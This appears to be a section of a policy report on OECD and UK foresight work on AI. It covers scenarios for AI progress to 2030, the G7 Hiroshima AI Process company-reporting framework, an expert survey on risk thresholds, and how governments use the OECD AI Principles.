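The interviewed experts' own expectations for 2030 matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought even superintelligence was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities for decades. A minister who read only the executive summary would miss this leaning towards the two middle scenarios, perhaps the most practical information in the paper.

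Governments could also watch which path AI is following, but the paths may be hard to tell apart early on. If one doubling in task length takes seven months, the next takes 9.1 months if progress slows, seven if it continues and 6.3 if it accelerates. The last two differ by only about three weeks, well within the uncertainty of such measurements. Officials who wait until they are sure that progress is accelerating may have little time to prepare.

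The paper describes its 10% speed-up as "relatively arbitrary", but the projected date depends heavily on it. By the paper's calculation, AI would reach the level of "Progress Accelerates" in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, but not until 2034 if each came only 3% faster. With no speed-up, it could still get there by 2037. A policy that makes sense only if AI never reaches this level is therefore a poor long-term choice, even for a government that expects steady progress.

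The paper uses information available up to October 2025, and AI systems have improved considerably since then, especially in mathematics and software. In those fields, the plateau at 2025 levels described in "Progress Stalls", the lower end of the range, has not happened. A later plateau is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a halt. A government using the scenarios now should still consider a stall, but one that starts from what current systems can do.

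## Company reporting under the Hiroshima process and use by national governments

Hobbs and colleagues left governments to decide how to respond to the 2030 scenarios. The OECD has a more direct tool for AI companies, the Hiroshima reporting framework, which was the G7's idea and which the OECD has run since 2025. Organisations fill in a voluntary questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

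### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the spread of generative AI. On 30 October, G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct with 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include identifying risks, monitoring released systems for weaknesses and reporting publicly, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a collection of documents from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

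Because the code is voluntary, the G7 also needed a way to tell who was following it. It committed itself to finding one in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, and a working group under Italy's presidency asked the OECD to develop it. OECD staff drafted a questionnaire with help from experts in business, universities and civil society, and tested it from 19 July to 6 September 2024. (The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the starting date.)

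Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in the pilot, from large technology companies to start-ups and auditing firms. Half of the countries were outside the G7. No organisation from France or Italy took part, even though Italy was chairing the G7.

The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) reports that participants liked the questionnaire's coverage but found it repetitive. Fourteen asked for overlapping questions to be merged, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and four worried about having to publish confidential information. Nine wanted explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Definitions matter because if each company decides which risks are unreasonable, two companies can both report avoiding them while accepting very different dangers.

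### What companies report

The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists 13 developers that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the first version, organisations answered 39 open questions in seven sections. They explained, for example, how they test for risks, what they publish about a system's limits, how they handle incidents and how they tell people that content is AI-generated. The last two sections covered safety research and wider benefits to society.

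The OECD checks these answers only lightly. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate and report again each year. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, no answer is missing and the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. A listing on the website is not an endorsement or a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation whose actions are inconsistent with its report, but it would probably have to hear about the problem from a journalist, a regulator or an employee.

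In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the organisations had at least 250 employees. Organisations could take part only if they were based in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or had signed up to the Recommendation, so Chinese developers were excluded. The reviewers also counted 57 countries in a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, but organisations from only eight countries had submitted a report.

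The reports were hard to compare because they varied in length, from 9 to 60 pages, and in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, while ten mixed these with details of particular models. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might find a general safety policy in one report and test results for a single model in the other. Bogen and colleagues, who also surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved, concluded that the open format had attracted a wide range of organisations but made their reports harder to compare.

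### The 2026 version

The OECD tried to fix this in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026 after a pilot in seven countries. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI can focus on the questions that apply to them, which should make reporting easier for small firms. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and a preparatory school.

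Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for use in its next analysis. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November, gives the deadline as 15 January 2027, so more of the pledged reports could still arrive in time.

The new format already allows some simple counts. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026). Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. Assessing the whole system is useful because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window. But these counts rely on the organisations'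 own accounts, which do not show that the practices work.

### Looking for a link to foresight

Neither the OECD's pilot report nor the G7's overview mentions the Expert Group on AI Futures or the Strategic Foresight Unit. The questionnaire's seven sections deal mainly with what organisations do now, and none focuses on scenarios or long-term AI progress. The evidence of influence is much stronger for the AI Principles, since the OECD says that the G7's code builds on them.

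Some staff were involved in both the Expert Group and the work on company reporting. Karine Perset, whose team helped to run the Expert Group, co-wrote the OECD's analysis of the first company reports (Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*). Eunseo Dana Choi presented a survey to the Expert Group in November 2024 and co-wrote both 2026 blog posts on company reporting. They could easily have brought ideas from the Expert Group into the reporting work, but no document shows that they did.

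The questions about agents are the ones most plausibly influenced by foresight. The Expert Group started work on agents in March 2025, more than a year before version 2.0 covered them. However, the OECD explains the addition by the growing use of agents, which was evident by 2026 without a foresight exercise.

### The survey on risk thresholds

Choi, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave the Expert Group a presentation on thresholds for advanced AI. It was the part of the foresight work closest to the questions companies face in their reports.

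A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. A rule might require outside testing of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or any that can carry out a serious cyber-attack. A model's capabilities indicate its danger better than computing power, which is only a rough guide, but they are harder to measure and the tests for them are less reliable.

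The survey received answers from 166 members of the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, probably less than half of its membership, and another 45 people or organisations responded to a public consultation.

Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds on their own, and that different purposes call for different kinds of threshold. They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable, well justified and able to survive changes in technology, and they wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a developer had crossed one.

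Respondents were less sure how to make thresholds work. People who help set a threshold may have a financial interest in where it falls, and there are few reliable ways to estimate risks or measure what a model can do. Respondents also disagreed about what should happen when a developer exceeds a threshold, which is arguably the most serious problem because a threshold has little effect without an agreed consequence.

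In the discussion that followed, some members of the Expert Group wanted to separate how likely a model is to cause harm, which is partly a matter of evidence, from how much risk a society should tolerate, which is a value judgement that better tests will not settle. Others doubted that thresholds were always the right tool. Thresholds make sense for speed limits, where danger rises sharply above a certain point, but not every AI risk follows that pattern.

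The OECD called the results preliminary, and its summary of the meeting records no decision to adopt a threshold. An agreed threshold might have helped the nine pilot participants who did not know what counted as an "unreasonable" risk, but the OECD's report on the pilot does not refer to the survey.

### The Principles in national policy

Governments have used the AI Principles much more visibly than the OECD's foresight work. The clearest example is the OECD's updated definition of an "AI system", which the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) also lists the United States and the United Nations as using the definition and the OECD's account of an AI system's lifecycle in rules or guidance. With a common definition, a company does not have to work out separately in each place whether its product counts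 as AI, although its legal duties may still differ.

National AI strategies are weaker evidence of the Principles' influence. Only a few countries had one in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents did, and three more were preparing one, according to the OECD. Most of these strategies share themes with the Principles, such as inclusive growth, research and skills. But governments had other reasons to write AI strategies in those years, and they would probably have supported inclusive growth and skills without the Principles.

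Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies draw on the OECD AI Principles, and the OECD says that the cross-sector principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect them. In its guidance on risk management, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a related OECD scheme for classifying AI systems.

Putting the Principles into practice is harder than accepting them. An official who agrees that AI should be explainable still has to decide what a benefits office must tell someone whose claim it has refused. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that explainability, privacy and freedom from bias can be particularly hard to achieve in advanced systems. They write that many tools exist to help, but that people struggle to find them and to know which work best. To address this, the OECD offers an online catalogue of tools, which version 2.0 of the Hiroshima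 framework now links to.

Few governments check whether their strategies work. Canada had set up an observatory to monitor its own, but in 2024 the OECD described such arrangements as "still rare". The number of strategies is therefore very weak evidence of what they have achieved.

### Advice on using foresight

*Steering AI's Future* is also the OECD's main advice to governments on using foresight in AI policy. It applies a general OECD framework for emerging technologies, which has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Foresight is part of strategic intelligence, along with monitoring current events.

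Besides scenarios, the paper's foresight methods include expert surveys, trend analysis and "horizon scanning", a search for early signs of change. Perset and colleagues recommend combining them with tools such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects news reports of harm from AI. The monitor misses anything journalists do not cover, and a list of past incidents cannot by itself show where AI is heading.

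The paper is a rare documented case of foresight work passing through the policy committees. Three members of the foresight unit, including Rafał Kierzenkowski and Hamish Hobbs, commented on it. Jamie Berryhill, who had presented the Expert Group's early survey results, contributed substantially to the section on strategic intelligence, which reprints the group's priority benefits, risks and policies. AIGO's delegates gave input, and the Digital Policy Committee approved the paper in December 2024. That committee also proposes changes to the AI Principles, so the delegates responsible for proposing them had received the experts' priorities.

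Approval did not commit them to those priorities, and the paper calls the list "illustrative". To show foresight in practice, Perset and colleagues describe the OECD's own Expert Group, but they name no government that had used the method for AI. The OECD's 2024 report to the Council mentions groups in France and Canada that advise on current and future AI issues, but it does not say whether they use scenarios or have drawn on the OECD's work.

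### The British scenarios for 2030

The United Kingdom was already using AI scenarios when the OECD's advice came out in February 2025. Its Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials, developed a set in 2023 and published it in April 2025.

More than 70 experts contributed to that first set. The team chose five major uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the combinations whose outcomes made little sense together, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

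The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates this work. It uses the same basic method and adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect of AI on jobs. Its five new scenarios follow three paths of technical progress, similar to three of the OECD's four.

| British path to 2030 | AI's abilities | British scenarios | Closest OECD scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Progress Slows |
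| Continuation | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Progress Continues |
| Take-off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates |

The British set has no equivalent of the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, probably because AI has already passed that scenario's limit. According to the British figures, AI systems could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a success rate of around 50% by February 2026. These tasks are three times as long as those at which progress levels off in the OECD's scenario.

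The British scenarios also cover how people use AI, which the OECD's largely leave out. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" assume similar technology, but in the first, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the second, AI displaces large numbers of office workers and much of the profit goes abroad. A finance ministry planning its tax revenue would need to know which of these to expect, and it could not work that out from the AI's capability.

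### Who influenced whom?

The British document cites the OECD's trajectories paper and credits two people closely involved in the OECD's work with advice or review: Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the Expert Group, and Hamish Hobbs, who by then worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Its three paths of slower, steady and faster progress could owe something to the OECD, though they are also obvious choices. The Government Office for Science attributes its method to its own futures toolkit and an established technique for combining uncertainties, and it had settled on that method more than two years before the OECD paper appeared.

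British work may have had some influence on the OECD paper. The British delegation commented on it, and Jonas Sandbrink gave an interview for it. He was from the UK's AI Security Institute, which later helped to write the British scenarios. This does not show that the 2023 scenarios shaped the OECD's. The most likely explanation is that a small group of specialists was exchanging ideas, rather than one body simply copying the other.

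The United Kingdom has gone further in using scenarios. The Government Office for Science left British government action out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own policies and test them. It also explains how to do this and how to work backwards from a preferred future to the steps needed now.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the scenarios, "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". Officials assumed that very capable AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. They then tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

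Leaving out the two slower scenarios kept the exercise manageable, but the department's remaining three do not test which plans would fail if AI progress slowed. For example, a hospital that cut its training places because it expected AI to do more of the work would struggle. The officials explain their method in some detail but do not name a policy they changed because of it.
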